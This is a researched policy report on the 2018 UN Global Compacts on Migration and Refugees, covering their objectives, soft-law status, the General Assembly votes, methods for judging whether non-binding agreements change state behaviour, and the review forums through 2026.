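# Did the Global Compacts on Migration and Refugees Change What States Do, and What Follows for Governing AI

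## What states agreed to in the two compacts

The United Nations General Assembly approved the Global Compact for Safe, Orderly and Regular Migration and the Global Compact on Refugees in December 2018. The migration compact has 23 objectives for how governments should handle migration, from collecting data to returning people who have no right to stay. The refugee compact has four objectives and deals mainly with how other countries can help the few that host most of the world's refugees. The compacts create no legal duties and depend on voluntary pledges and on forums every four years at which governments report on progress. Most international commitments on artificial intelligence have taken a similar form so far, which makes the compacts' record relevant to governing AI.

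### One declaration, two texts

Both compacts began with a summit in New York on 19 September 2016, where the UN General Assembly adopted the *New York Declaration for Refugees and Migrants* (2016) without a vote. In the declaration, governments committed to drawing up the two compacts. One of its two annexes is a "comprehensive refugee response framework", a standard plan for how host governments, UN agencies and donors act together when large numbers of refugees arrive. The other is a plan for negotiating the migration compact.

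In June 2016, three months before the summit, the ambassadors of Jordan and Ireland, who were leading the talks, circulated a first draft, the UN General Assembly's *Zero Draft of Outcome Document for 19 September 2016 High-Level Meeting* (2016). It proposed that leaders adopt a "Global Compact on Responsibility-Sharing for Refugees" at the summit and leave only the migration compact until 2018. Responsibility-sharing means helping another state that hosts refugees, by contributing money or admitting some of the refugees. Leaders instead postponed the refugee compact as well and annexed the response framework. By 2018, the refugee compact's title no longer included "responsibility-sharing".

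The law gave governments a reason to write separate compacts for refugees and migrants, even though the two groups often travel the same routes and face the same dangers. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention and its 1967 Protocol, a refugee is a person outside their own country who cannot or will not return because of a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Regional agreements in Africa and Latin America extend the term to people fleeing war and general violence. No legal definition of "migrant" applies as widely, and the migration compact does not supply one. In practice, the compact uses the word for people who move to another country and do not come under refugee law. Under its first objective, governments promised to keep working on a statistical definition.

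In paragraph 4 of the UN General Assembly's *Global Compact for Safe, Orderly and Regular Migration* (2018), states affirmed that migrants and refugees have the same human rights but are "distinct groups governed by separate legal frameworks", and that only refugees are entitled to the special protection of refugee law. This distinction mattered to negotiators, and when the United Nations (2018) sent governments a revised draft that March, the covering letter listed clarifications of the distinctions between migrants and refugees and between regular and irregular migration (with or without legal permission to enter or stay).

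Governments negotiated the migration compact among themselves, while the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, wrote the refugee compact after consulting them.

### The migration compact's 23 objectives

Each objective consists of a commitment followed by a list of actions from which governments promise to "draw". In *The Global Compact for Safe, Orderly and Regular Migration*, the international lawyer Chetail (2020) counts 187 actions in all. A government can leave out a particular action without breaking its promise, provided it pursues the commitment in some other way.

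In Objective 13, governments committed to detain migrants only as a last resort, after assessing each case individually, and for the shortest possible time. The actions include independent monitoring, access to free or affordable legal advice, and "working to end" the detention of children, with no deadline.

Objective 20 concerns remittances, the money that migrants send home. One of its actions is to draw up a road map to bring the average cost of a transfer below 3 per cent and to eliminate, by 2030, the routes on which it exceeds 5 per cent. This is the only numerical target among the compact's actions, and governments took it from the UN development goals of 2015. A fall in fees after 2018 would therefore not by itself show that the compact had an effect.

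Under Objective 21, on return, states committed to take back their own nationals. In the same paragraph, they committed to uphold the bans on collective expulsion and on returning anyone who would face a foreseeable risk of death or torture. The actions listed under the objective include helping to identify nationals and issuing the travel documents that a deportation usually requires.

Together, the objectives look like a bargain. Governments of destination countries got language on border management, smuggling and return, and governments of origin countries got language on remittances, fair recruitment, recognition of qualifications, portable pensions and more legal routes. But neither side's commitments depend on the other side keeping its own. Chetail finds no order of priority among the 23 objectives and notes that most of the actions are operational, such as sharing information, running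 awareness campaigns and training officials. The list is so broad that in almost any year, almost any government can point to something it has done under at least one objective.

Funding is also voluntary. States set up a UN mechanism to help governments carry out the compact. It includes a start-up fund for projects, which depends on what governments and other donors choose to give.

### The refugee compact's four objectives

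The refugee compact has four aims:

- to ease pressure on the countries that host refugees;
- to build refugees' self-reliance, meaning their ability to support themselves, chiefly through work and education;
- to widen access to third countries, that is, countries other than the one a refugee fled and the one that first took them in;
- to support conditions in the country of origin that allow return in safety and dignity.

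The main route under the third aim is resettlement, which means moving a refugee from the first host country to another state that has agreed to admit that person. Other routes include family reunion and visas for study or work. The whole compact works through pledges, which are voluntary promises of money, places for refugees, policy changes or other help. Each government or organisation enters its own pledges in a public register.

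The refugee compact addresses a gap in the 1951 Convention. A state that has joined the Convention may not send a refugee back to a place where their life or freedom would be threatened, a rule that lawyers call non-refoulement. It also owes the refugees on its territory specific things, including access to the courts, elementary schooling and identity papers. These duties begin when a refugee comes under a state's jurisdiction. The drafters acknowledged in the preamble that granting asylum could place heavy burdens on certain countries and that a solution needed international cooperation, but no article obliges a state to pay another's costs or to admit refugees from another host country. Responsibility for refugees therefore depends mostly on geography and falls mostly on countries next to a war.

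UN News' *UN affirms ‘historic’ global compact to support world’s refugees* (2018) reported that more than 68.5 million people had been forced to flee by the time of the vote, including 25.4 million refugees who had crossed a border. According to Daily Sabah's *UN approves compact to support world's refugees amid US objection* (2018), the refugee compact was meant to ease the burden on the small number of nations that host most refugees. It sets no quota or scale of contributions, so each government decides what to offer, if anything.

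### What "non-legally binding" means

Lawyers call texts of this kind soft law, which Chetail defines as a non-binding instrument that states use to frame their future actions within a common line of conduct. Hard law, by contrast, is law that the International Court of Justice can apply in a dispute between states. It consists chiefly of treaties, custom (a general practice that states accept as law) and general principles of law.

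In paragraph 7 of the migration compact, states called it a "non-legally binding, cooperative framework", so a government cannot breach international law merely by ignoring one of its objectives. No parliament had to ratify the compact, and no state can bring a case against another over it. In paragraph 15, states reaffirmed each state's sovereign right to set its own migration policy in conformity with international law. They also agreed that the compact's authority rests on its consensual nature, credibility, collective ownership, joint implementation, and follow-up and review.

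The compacts did not change states' existing legal duties. A state that detains a migrant arbitrarily violates the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights if it is a party to that treaty, whether or not it voted for the migration compact. The same holds for the ban on returning people to torture in the Convention against Torture and for the non-refoulement rule in the 1951 Refugee Convention. Chetail distinguishes a text's form from its content, since a treaty can be too vague to require anything and a soft text can repeat rules that are already binding. The migration compact repeats many such rules, on discrimination, arbitrary detention, collective expulsion and the best interests of the child, so a government that honours one of them may simply be obeying older law.

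The compact also leaves out some existing rules. Chetail regards the right to leave any country as the most serious omission, since twelve human rights conventions contain it and states had restated it in the New York Declaration two years earlier. The objective on saving migrants' lives does not mention the law of the sea, which has long required the rescue of people in distress. The omitted rules remain in force, but Chetail worries that restating only some rules may weaken the others over time, as governments get used to citing the compact's softer text.

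Guild and Wieland argue in *The UN Global Compact for Safe, Orderly and Regular Migration* that the non-binding compact can also influence how binding treaties are interpreted. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the standard rule for how to read a treaty, an interpreter takes account of later practice in applying the treaty if that practice establishes that the parties agree on its meaning. Suppose a human rights treaty forbids "arbitrary" detention without defining the word. If governments applying the treaty regularly use the compact's tests of necessity, proportionality and individual assessment, their practice becomes evidence of what they take "arbitrary" to mean, and a court may rely on it. The compact would still not be binding, but it would help settle what the treaty had required all along.

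In a statement of 7 December 2018, which Guild and Wieland reproduce, the US mission to the UN objected that the word "compact" implies legal obligation, and that others might present the compact's commitments as legal duties or as evidence of an international consensus. It rejected any such claim in advance.

This route is open only in limited cases, because the practice has to show agreement among the parties to the treaty in question. That is hard to show when the text includes a disclaimer and several of those parties refused to support it. The compact probably has the most weight where it states a rule that nearly every government already accepts, and the least where it goes further. Guild and Wieland point to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a 1948 General Assembly resolution that many jurisdictions now treat as a source of law. But no state voted against the Declaration,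 and much of its later force came from treaties that governments negotiated on the basis of it.

### Why governments chose this form

The migration compact might have been partly binding. Guild and Wieland recount that in February 2017 the UN Special Representative on migration proposed a framework with both binding and non-binding elements, but hope for binding elements faded during the process. The European Commission was one of the strongest advocates of a purely non-binding text, because under EU law only such a text would let it claim to negotiate alone on behalf of the member states. The member states still refused to give it that role.

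A binding UN treaty on the rights of migrant workers and their families, usually called the Migrant Workers Convention, had existed since 1990, but by 2018 no EU member state had ratified it, and neither had the United States or Canada. A new treaty would have needed the consent of the same governments. A non-binding text let them endorse a wide agenda while keeping control over admission, and it let the compact's supporters play down how much was at stake. El Salvador's representative told the General Assembly that states were "tidying up" rather than discussing anything new.

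Cost was the obstacle to a binding agreement on refugees. Hosting them is an open-ended expense that at present falls on the neighbours of countries in crisis. A binding formula for sharing responsibility would have made states that refugees seldom reach legally liable for part of that expense, so those states had little reason to sign. Pledges allowed them to accept the principle of sharing responsibility and decide for themselves how much to contribute.

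### The votes

The General Assembly voted on the refugee compact first, approving it on 17 December 2018 by 181 votes to 2, with 3 abstentions. The vote was on a broader resolution about UNHCR's work, *Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Refugees* (2018), so the count measures support for the agency as well as for the compact. Hungary and the United States voted against. Eritrea and Libya abstained, but UN sources differ on the third abstention. UN News lists the Dominican Republic, while the UN's meeting summary, *General Assembly Endorses Landmark Global Compact on Refugees*, lists Liberia.

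The migration compact met more opposition. At a conference in Marrakesh on 10 and 11 December, 164 states adopted it. Eight days later the General Assembly endorsed it by 152 votes to 5, with 12 abstentions and 24 states not voting, according to the roll call for the UN General Assembly's *Global Compact for Safe, Orderly and Regular Migration* (2018). Czechia, Hungary, Israel, Poland and the United States voted against. The abstainers were Algeria, Australia, Austria, Bulgaria, Chile, Italy, Latvia, Libya, Liechtenstein, Romania, Singapore and Switzerland.

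Most of the 24 states that did not vote were small or poor, and their absence probably means little. The important resistance came from countries that receive migrants or lie on the routes to them. Nine of the EU's 28 members at the time did not vote in favour: three voted against, five abstained and Slovakia did not vote. Several of these governments had taken part in the negotiations and withdrew their support only in the last months of 2018, after a social media campaign spread the claim that the compact would create a right to migrate. The text contains no such right, and those governments withdrew despite the disclaimer in paragraph 7.

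## How to tell whether a non-binding compact changed what states did

A government that voted for the compacts and later admitted more refugees may have acted because of them, or because of an election, a war in a neighboring country or a plan made years before. Judging the compacts' effect requires estimating what governments would have done if the General Assembly had never endorsed them.

### Compliance and effect

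A state complies if it does what it said it would do. The effect of a compact is the difference between what a state did and what it would have done without the compact. The two can come apart badly. Suppose two states each pledge to resettle a number of refugees in a given year:

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Would have admitted anyway | 900 | 1,000 |
| Pledged | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Admitted | 1,000 | 3,000 |
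| Compliance | 100 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Effect | 100 | 2,000 |

State A kept its promise in full and admitted 100 more refugees than it otherwise would have, while State B fell 2,000 places short of its promise but admitted 2,000 more.

The top row of the table, the number of refugees a state would have admitted anyway, is the only one that is hard to fill in, because it is always an estimate. Pledges are public, and governments count arrivals. If State B had already planned to admit 3,000 refugees before anyone proposed a compact, the compact's effect would fall from 2,000 to zero. The top row also determines how much of a pledge is additional, meaning beyond what the state already did or planned. With the table's figures, 100 of State A's pledged places are additional and 4,000 of State B's.

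A compact can also have a negative effect. A government that would have admitted 1,200 refugees might pledge 1,000, admit only that many and report full compliance. Some critics of the migration compact similarly feared that states would use it as an excuse to bypass human rights treaties. In *The dynamic relationship between the Global Compact for Migration and Human Rights*, Bast, Wessels and Farahat (2022) find no legal support for this in the compact's text, but add that much depends on how governments carry out the compact.

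### Why a good compliance record can mislead

By the early 1990s, some scholars had found that states mostly comply with their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations. These scholars blamed most violations on unclear wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and recommended discussion and technical help over sanctions. If they were right, the compacts' lack of penalties would matter little.

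Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding that compliance is high but not the conclusion drawn from it. States choose which agreements to make and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break, so high compliance may show only that they promised little. The article compares this to a school board member who wants to know whether rehearsals matter. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 per cent less than before, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts about the same number of mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without checking whether her own orchestras switched to easier music.

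Downs and colleagues define an agreement's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a state can gain by cheating. In their model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent if they had no treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent survives if each country expects two periods of retaliation for cheating. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but deeper agreements need stronger enforcement wherever each side would gain by cheating while the other complied. States need no enforcement where they all want a common rule and none would gain by breaking it.

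The compacts include promises of both sorts. Governments give up little by adopting a common statistical definition of "migrant", and they all benefit from using the same one. Paying for refugees in another country is expensive, and each government would prefer that others paid. Neither compact has penalties, so if the argument is right, governments will keep the easy promises and avoid or break the expensive ones. A high rate of kept pledges would fit that prediction as well as it would fit a successful compact.

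Downs and colleagues offer suggestive historical evidence. Arms control scholars describe the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s as both the most ambitious arms agreement ever made and the one that states violated most. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had a much better compliance record, but most of the cuts in emissions came before states ratified it. Downs and colleagues take this as a sign that the protocol was shallow. But governments and companies may have made those early cuts because they expected the treaty.

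Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, studied the same problem with much better data. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, governments promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions with foreigners. Each member decides when to accept this obligation, so von Stein could compare signatories with non-signatories in every year from 1967 to 1997. In roughly the four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent. Even long before that, they had been less likely to restrict payments than states that never signed. The Fund usually urged governments to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Signing therefore at least partly confirmed a change that governments had already made.

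Comparing signatories with non-signatories is therefore like testing a drug by letting people choose whether to take it and then comparing their health. Medical researchers avoid this problem by assigning the drug at random, which nobody can do with a treaty. Von Stein instead used a statistical model that allows for unmeasured causes, such as a government's belief in open markets, that might lead it both to sign and to lift restrictions. With that correction, the legal commitment itself appeared to have little effect.

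### The case that agreements do change behaviour

The political scientist Beth Simmons had estimated in 2000 that signing Article VIII made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, defended that estimate. They put von Stein's figure at 13 points and argued that most of the gap came from other choices in the model, such as how to allow for the time since a state's last restriction. They ran von Stein's model with and without the correction for selection and found that it lowered the estimated effect by only about 4 points. They then compared signatories with the non-signatories that most resembled them, a technique called matching, and got an effect close to the original estimate.

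Simmons and Hopkins also suggest that the agreement may have caused part of the fall from 70 to 31 per cent before signing, because a government that intends to sign has a reason to bring its policy into line first. Von Stein had considered this and thought it unlikely, partly because states imposed restrictions more often in later years than in the year they signed.

The exchange did not settle how large the effect was, and specialists working from the same data produced one estimate twice as large as the other. They disagreed even though Article VIII contains a fairly precise rule and states accepted it at different times over three decades of yearly records. The effect of the migration compact will probably be harder to measure, because it has 23 objectives and nearly all the states that endorsed it did so on the same day. The argument about early compliance also affects the choice of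 starting date. Governments agreed in September 2016 to write the compacts, so a comparison that starts in December 2018 would miss anything they did in anticipation.

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons argued more broadly that treaties work through domestic politics. Governments seldom punish one another for abusing their own people. But once a government has ratified a treaty, its citizens can use it to get an issue onto the legislative agenda, bring lawsuits and organise protest. *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons 2012) notes that earlier statistical studies had found no benefit from ratification, and suggests that they lacked a theory of where to look. The effects should appear mainly in countries whose political system is in flux, because people in stable democracies already have most of the rights in question and people in stable autocracies have little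 chance of winning them. Simmons found such effects across several kinds of rights and calls the evidence "pretty compelling". If this is right, an average across all states can hide a real change in some of them.

Simmons also ran a survey experiment in the United States and Colombia between 2005 and 2011. Well-informed respondents said whether their government should follow rules against psychological abuse of detainees, even if this made it harder to gather intelligence. A random half also read that the Convention against Torture, a treaty their country had ratified, outlaws such abuse. The results suggest that people who know of a legal commitment hold their government to it. The test was properly randomised, but it measured opinions about a binding treaty.

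Simmons accepts that agreements without legal force may raise expectations much as treaties do, but points out that in some countries courts can enforce a treaty. The compacts face a further difficulty because the people with most to gain from them, migrants and refugees, usually cannot vote where they live. Refugees waiting for resettlement do not live in the country whose government decides whether to admit them. Both groups have few means of pressing their case, so they depend on charities, employers, lawyers and sympathetic voters to do it for them.

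### How a text without force could work

There are at least five routes by which a compact might change what governments do, and each should leave a different trace.

A compact may spread information. An official might hear at a review forum that another country has found a workable alternative to detaining migrants, and copy it. If that happened, the new policy should come after the exchange and resemble the other country's, and internal papers should mention where the idea came from.

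Governments may also care about their reputation. Bast and colleagues argue that others can use a soft-law text as a standard for judging a government, which then has to keep justifying itself, and that this can make non-compliance politically or economically damaging. If so, we would expect governments to act shortly before a forum and to favour steps that an audience can see. A burst of announcements that fades after the forum would show that reputation influences governments, but only superficially.

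Domestic campaigners and courts may use the text. A United Nations University (2018) essay on the Marrakesh conference called the migration compact "political ammunition" for people who want a more rational policy. It compared the compact to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a non-binding accord between the Western and Soviet blocs whose human rights clauses later inspired democracy activists. Evidence of this effect would be a campaigner, legislator or judge relying on the compact before a decision that then goes their way. A citation alone is weak evidence, since advocates cite whatever helps them and a judge may reach the same result from an older treaty.

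Funding can change what states do in ways that a compact's text alone cannot. If a donor or development bank offers a host country funds on condition that it lets refugees work, the reform should follow the offer, match its conditions and perhaps stall when payments do. But the funder might have made the same offer without the compact, so crediting the compact would require evidence that it brought in new money or changed the terms.

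Lastly, governments may adopt shared standards because matching other countries' forms, definitions and procedures is convenient. Of the ways a compact could influence states, this is the only one where the lack of penalties hardly matters. If it happens, the compact's wording should appear in national rules, possibly even in states that voted against it.

### From words to outcomes

Evidence about a compact can come from any of five levels, illustrated here with refugees' access to work. The lowest level is words, as when a minister praises the principle in a speech. The second is a pledge to open the labour market. The third is law, when the parliament or a ministry changes the rules. The fourth is practice, when officials issue permits at a price refugees can afford. The highest is the outcome, when more refugees have jobs or earn more in them.

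A government can stop at any of these levels. At higher levels, evidence is harder to fake and more expensive to collect. Outcomes also depend on things a government does not control. For example, a recession can leave refugees without work in a country that has issued every permit it promised. It is therefore usually fairest to judge a state by its practice, while outcomes show whether refugees are better off.

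Even solid evidence that a state changed its practice does not show what caused the change. *How integration of refugees into national health systems became a global priority* shows that the effort to treat refugees in ordinary public clinics began well before the compacts. UNHCR adopted a policy on refugees in cities in 2009 and issued guidance on health insurance for refugees in 2012. A host country that opened its clinics to refugees in 2019 may have been following this older trend.

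The official measure of the refugee compact's success does not show whether the compact changed what states did. The compact defines success as progress towards its four objectives, which UNHCR's *Global Compact on Refugees Indicator Report* (2025) tracks with 16 indicators. Progress can have many causes, and a lack of progress does not show that the compact had no effect. Conditions may get worse because the number of refugees has risen, even if the compact kept them from getting worse still.

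### Why a clean experiment is missing

The ideal test would compare states that joined a compact with similar states that did not, in a period without other large shocks, using figures from a source with no stake in the result, but none of these conditions is met.

Only two states voted against the refugee compact, which leaves almost no opponents to compare with its supporters. More states refused the migration compact, but they already differed from the states that supported it. PISM's *Signing the Global Compact on Migration (GCM)*, a commentary from a Polish foreign policy institute, notes that some provisions, including those on detention and access to social services, contradicted existing practice in several countries. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, thought it likely that the ten countries it counted as dropping out had already moved towards more restrictive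 policies at home. If these countries now treat migrants more harshly than others do, they may have done so before the compact too.

The pandemic began about fifteen months after the votes. Two years on, the Migration Policy Institute's *The Divergent Trajectories of the Global Migration and Refugee Compacts* observed that circumstances had changed in ways neither compact anticipated. Devex, an international development news outlet, reported that organisations had redirected some refugee pledges to work on COVID-19, such as vaccination. One of its interviewees accepted that the pandemic had a huge effect but said it "shouldn't be used as an excuse". In February 2022, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine drove millions of people into other European countries. Low resettlement in 2020 and Europe's admission of Ukrainians therefore do not show whether the refugee compact worked.

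The UN bodies that run the process also produce much of the evidence about it. UNHCR organises the refugee forum, keeps the register of pledges and publishes the main assessments. Those who made pledges supply the progress data themselves, in updates that UNHCR invites through its *Pledges & Contributions Dashboard*. UNHCR's *Pledge Stocktaking Report* (2025) calls the pledging framework "a powerful engine". UNHCR's announcement of its first set of indicators, which measured change since 2016, included the statement that the compact was "already making a difference", but a before-and-after comparison cannot support that claim. The same documents also report funding problems and gaps in the data. But UNHCR needs governments to keep pledging, which gives it a reason to present pledging as worthwhile.

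Even basic measurements for the migration compact came late. The Mixed Migration Centre's *Making the non-binding bind* (2018) noted at the time that the text contains no indicators or milestones. The final list of voluntary indicators came out in December 2024, six years after the vote, according to GIGA (2024), a German research institute that contributed to them. The gap was foreseeable, and in June 2019 InterAction (2019), an alliance of American aid organisations, was already asking for a baseline for the refugee compact and an account of which actions should lead to which results.

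No quantitative study appears to have estimated the effect of either compact on what states do. Searches of the web and two large archives of research papers found none, though they were not exhaustive. The closest work is descriptive. For example, InterAction analysed 815 pledges that more than 130 states made at the first refugee forum, which shows who promised what but not what they would have done without the compact. Economists have published careful studies of how the arrival of refugees affects host communities, but these do not measure the effect of the compact. The compacts' effect is therefore unknown, and the lack of causal studies is not evidence that it is zero.

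### What second-best designs remain

Downs and colleagues suggest two rough substitutes for the missing counterfactual: the situation when states signed, or a continuation of the trend before that. The result can depend on which is used. If a state had been admitting 100 more refugees each year, reached 1,000 in 2018 and admitted 1,500 in 2023, the effect is 500 measured against 2018 but zero measured against the trend. The trend is usually the better guide, but it fails when the conditions behind it change. Downs and colleagues make this point about the arms treaties signed around the end of the Cold War, which look very deep compared with earlier Soviet behaviour, although the political system that produced that behaviour no longer existed. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine have similarly made trends from before 2018 less reliable.

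A researcher can also match states that refused a compact with similar states that joined. For the migration compact, this could mean comparing the governments that pulled out late in 2018 with neighbours that had similar policies until then. The refusers were probably turning against migration anyway, so this comparison is more likely to exaggerate the compact's effect than to hide it. A finding of no difference would therefore be quite informative, unless the refusers had also quietly adopted the compact's standards. Comparing policy areas in which a state made pledges with those in which it made none is likely to exaggerate the effect too, since governments tend to pledge where they already mean to act.

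Researchers can also use process tracing, which means following a single decision through drafts, minutes and interviews to check whether and when the people who made it used the compact. This is slow, and officials may misremember or flatter themselves, but it is the most direct way to see whether the compact influenced the decision through one of the five routes. Simmons combined statistics with case studies of Chile, Israel, Japan and Colombia for this reason.

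Mokhnacheva's *Baseline Mapping of the Implementation of Commitments* (2022) set out a framework for recording where states stood on the migration compact's commitments about disasters and climate change. It appeared more than three years after the vote on the compact, so it can help measure later changes but not the earliest ones. The IOM, the UN's migration agency, has compared its own data on national migration policies with the compact's objectives, but only for governments that volunteered to take part.

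With evidence of this quality, it is reasonable to credit a compact with a change if the state's conduct departed from its earlier trend, the record traces a specific route from the compact to the decision, and no other cause, such as an election, an older law or a separate aid programme, explains the timing equally well. Evidence only that a state kept its pledge shows that it complied, but not that the compact changed what it did.

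## How the review forums work and who takes part

Both compacts are reviewed every four years, but the reviews work differently. Governments end each migration review by negotiating a joint declaration. The refugee forums produce no joint text, but they collect pledges, and UNHCR sums up the discussion afterwards.

| Year | Migration compact | Refugee compact |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | First forum (December) |
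| 2020–21 | First regional reviews | First indicator report and officials' meeting (late 2021) |
| 2022 | First forum and declaration (May) | |
| 2023 | | Second indicator report and second forum (late 2023) |
| 2024–25 | Second regional reviews | Third indicator report and officials' review (late 2025) |
| 2026 | Second forum and declaration (May) | |
| 2027 | | Third forum |

### The migration cycle

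A round of the migration process starts at the national level, where a government may write a voluntary report on what it has done under the compact. Some governments also adopt a national plan to carry it out. The UN Network on Migration issues guidelines for the reports, but as IOM's *Towards a Global Governance of Migration* (2024) explains, each country decides how to go about the work. A government can therefore write at length about the objectives on which it has progress to report and skip the rest, and it faces no consequences if it sends no report.

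The number of voluntary reports would be the simplest measure of participation, but searches found no total for 2022 or 2026, and no count of national plans. During one afternoon's debate at the 2026 forum, Albania, Kyrgyzstan and Peru mentioned their voluntary reports, and Ecuador mentioned a national plan for 2025 to 2029, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026). These governments chose to come and speak, so they are probably keener on the compact than the average UN member.

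The Secretary-General set up the Network in 2018 to help governments and to coordinate the UN's own work on the compact. IOM runs its secretariat, and 39 UN bodies belonged to it in 2024. The Network supports national plans and tracks governments' pledges on a dashboard. The start-up fund for projects, formally the Migration Multi-Partner Trust Fund, also gives seats to charities, trade unions, academics and businesses. The Network has no mandate to check a government's report against other evidence.

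Governments then compare their experiences in regional reviews. The latest took place in 2024 and 2025, including one for Latin America and the Caribbean in Santiago in March 2025. The Secretary-General also reports to the General Assembly on the whole compact every two years. UN staff choose what goes into that report, so it is more independent than a national one, but they rely heavily on information from governments and UN offices.

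A 2019 General Assembly resolution requires each forum to end in a Progress Declaration. Ambassadors from Kenya and Luxembourg took charge of the 2026 text on 16 February. According to the United Nations' *Co-facilitators and Co-chairs for the intergovernmental processes*, their mandate was to secure agreement "preferably before the beginning" of the forum. Talks ran from mid-March to the end of April, according to the Local Coalition for Migrants and Refugees' *Local Governments at the Second Review of the Global Compact for Migration* (2026). Governments had therefore negotiated the review's conclusions before the forum week opened on 4 May.

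The week began with a hearing for charities, unions, local authorities and other groups. Four round tables on 5 and 6 May covered the 23 objectives between them. According to the Global Taskforce's *From Local Actions to Global Impact* (2026), one round table covered six objectives, including those on basic services and remittances. It took up part of one afternoon in the official programme.

Ministers delivered their national statements on 7 and 8 May. Each had three minutes before the microphone cut off automatically. Most listed achievements, though a few named problems. Albania's minister said the country needed better local data, and Ecuador's spoke of xenophobia and pressure on local services.

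The general debate included no time for questions. North Macedonia's deputy minister, for example, said that the country detains people only as a last resort and after considering each case, which is almost exactly the standard in Objective 13. The chair then called on Angola, and nobody asked how many people North Macedonia had detained or for how long. Speakers at the hearing and the round tables can criticise governments, but those sessions don't examine countries one by one. The UN already does this in the Human Rights Council's Universal Periodic Review, where other governments question each state and make recommendations to which it has to respond.

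### Who was in the room in New York

The United States, which rejects the compact, took no part in the 2026 negotiations or the forum, according to *Every Life Is Sacred*, an account by the American human rights organisation UUSC. The rules set no penalty for staying away, and the United States could still vote when the declaration reached the General Assembly.

National governments also had some control over who else attended. The Local Coalition, a partnership of city networks, reports that local governments could not register in their own name and needed either their national government's approval or a place with a civil society organisation. Eleven local and regional governments and two of their associations still took part, four of these thirteen as members of their national delegation. The coalition asked for the declaration to make access easier at future forums, but the final text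 did not include its proposals.

The coalition found the 2026 forum harder to take part in than the one in 2022, citing short registration deadlines, American travel restrictions, smaller rooms and a lack of interpretation in the formal sessions. The coalition is not a neutral observer, since it campaigns for a bigger role for cities, but others had raised similar worries before the forum. In February, IDWF (2026), a federation of domestic workers' unions, published a letter in which unions and migrant groups asked the President of the General Assembly to protect migrants who attended. They also asked for future meetings to take place outside New York.

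The number of new pledges from local governments in the 2026 round is uncertain. The Local Coalition counts 43 and the Global Taskforce counts 57, although both give a total of 181 since 2022.

### How states adopted the two declarations

Negotiators of the 2022 progress declaration used a silence procedure, under which a draft stands unless a government objects by a deadline. In a letter to the President of the General Assembly, the two ambassadors leading the talks said that one delegation had objected to part of paragraph 12 (United Nations, 2022). The forum adopted the declaration after procedural votes on one paragraph (Sheill, *International Migration Review Forum Progress Declaration*, an analysis for the Quaker office at the UN). The General Assembly endorsed it without a vote on 7 June (UN General Assembly, *Progress Declaration of the International Migration Review Forum*, 2022).

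Some governments were still dissatisfied. In the UN General Assembly's meeting record, Ethiopia recalls its objection to the text, and Bulgaria says it does not regard the compact, the forum or their review outcomes as binding.

The 2026 forum adopted its declaration by consensus, without a vote, on 8 May, the Global Taskforce reports. The General Assembly voted to endorse the text on 20 May, with 147 states in favour, 6 against and 23 abstaining, according to *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change*, a United Nations press release covering the whole day's business. A voting table from the Swiss foreign ministry (Swiss FDFA, 2026) lists 32 abstentions, but UUSC also gives 23, so the Swiss figure may have its digits reversed.

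Czechia, Israel, Italy, Poland, Slovakia and the United States voted against. In the 2018 vote on the compact itself, Italy had abstained and Slovakia had not voted. Hungary, which had voted against the compact in 2018, was not among the six. Lithuania, which had voted for it, abstained.

Italy, also speaking for Czechia, Poland and Slovakia, complained that the declaration did not reflect a growing awareness of the differences between regular and irregular migration. Lithuania (2026) objected to anything that might lead irregular migrants to expect legal status, but said it remained committed to the compact's 23 objectives. Brazil, on behalf of a group of countries, regretted that there had been a vote at all.

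The result was close to that of 2018, with five fewer votes in favour and one more against. Governments appear much less united than in 2022, but the real change may be smaller, because some already had doubts then and expressed them only in written or spoken explanations.

### Whether the second declaration went further

If the reviews work as intended, each declaration should contain stronger, or at least more precise, requests to governments than the last. The clearest progress concerns indicators, which the migration compact originally lacked. In the 2022 declaration, states asked the Secretary-General to propose a limited set. This led to the voluntary list of December 2024, which the 2026 forum was the first that could have used. In the talks on the 2026 text, most EU governments were still asking for measurable progress through "data, indicators and peer learning", according to the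 *Statement on behalf of 25 EU Member States*, published by the EU's diplomatic service.

The 2022 declaration responded to deaths along migration routes by asking the Secretary-General to recommend how states could cooperate better on missing migrants. Governments also promised to widen and diversify regular pathways, meaning legal routes for work, study or family reunion, but set no number or date. The debate of 20 May 2026 gives only indirect evidence of whether the new declaration is stronger on either point. In the UN's summary, neither supporters nor opponents mention a new target or deadline, though the opponents would have had good reason to point one out. Norway, speaking for several supporters, stressed that the new declaration created no new legal obligations.

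Some of the 2026 text restates earlier commitments. *Reflections From the 2026 International Migration Review Forum (IMRF)* (2026), by the American migrants' rights network NNIRR, quotes a passage affirming that all migrants have human rights regardless of status. Sheill found the same principle in the 2022 declaration. The new text may put more weight on public services. WHO's *International Forum on migration calls for stronger action* (2026) describes a strong emphasis on fair access to health care and continuity of care, and the United States complained of repeated calls to provide basic services to all migrants. Both had reasons to emphasize these passages, WHO because health is its field and the United States because it opposed the text.

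### The refugee cycle

At the refugee forums of December 2019 and December 2023, governments, companies, charities and others announced pledges. Each decides what its pledge covers, how large it is and whether it has a deadline. By December 2025 UNHCR's register held 3,440 pledges, according to its *Outcomes of the Global Refugee Forum Progress Review 2025*. UNHCR also lists 47 "multi-stakeholder pledges". In this format, which it launched in 2023, many governments and organisations group their individual pledges around a shared goal.

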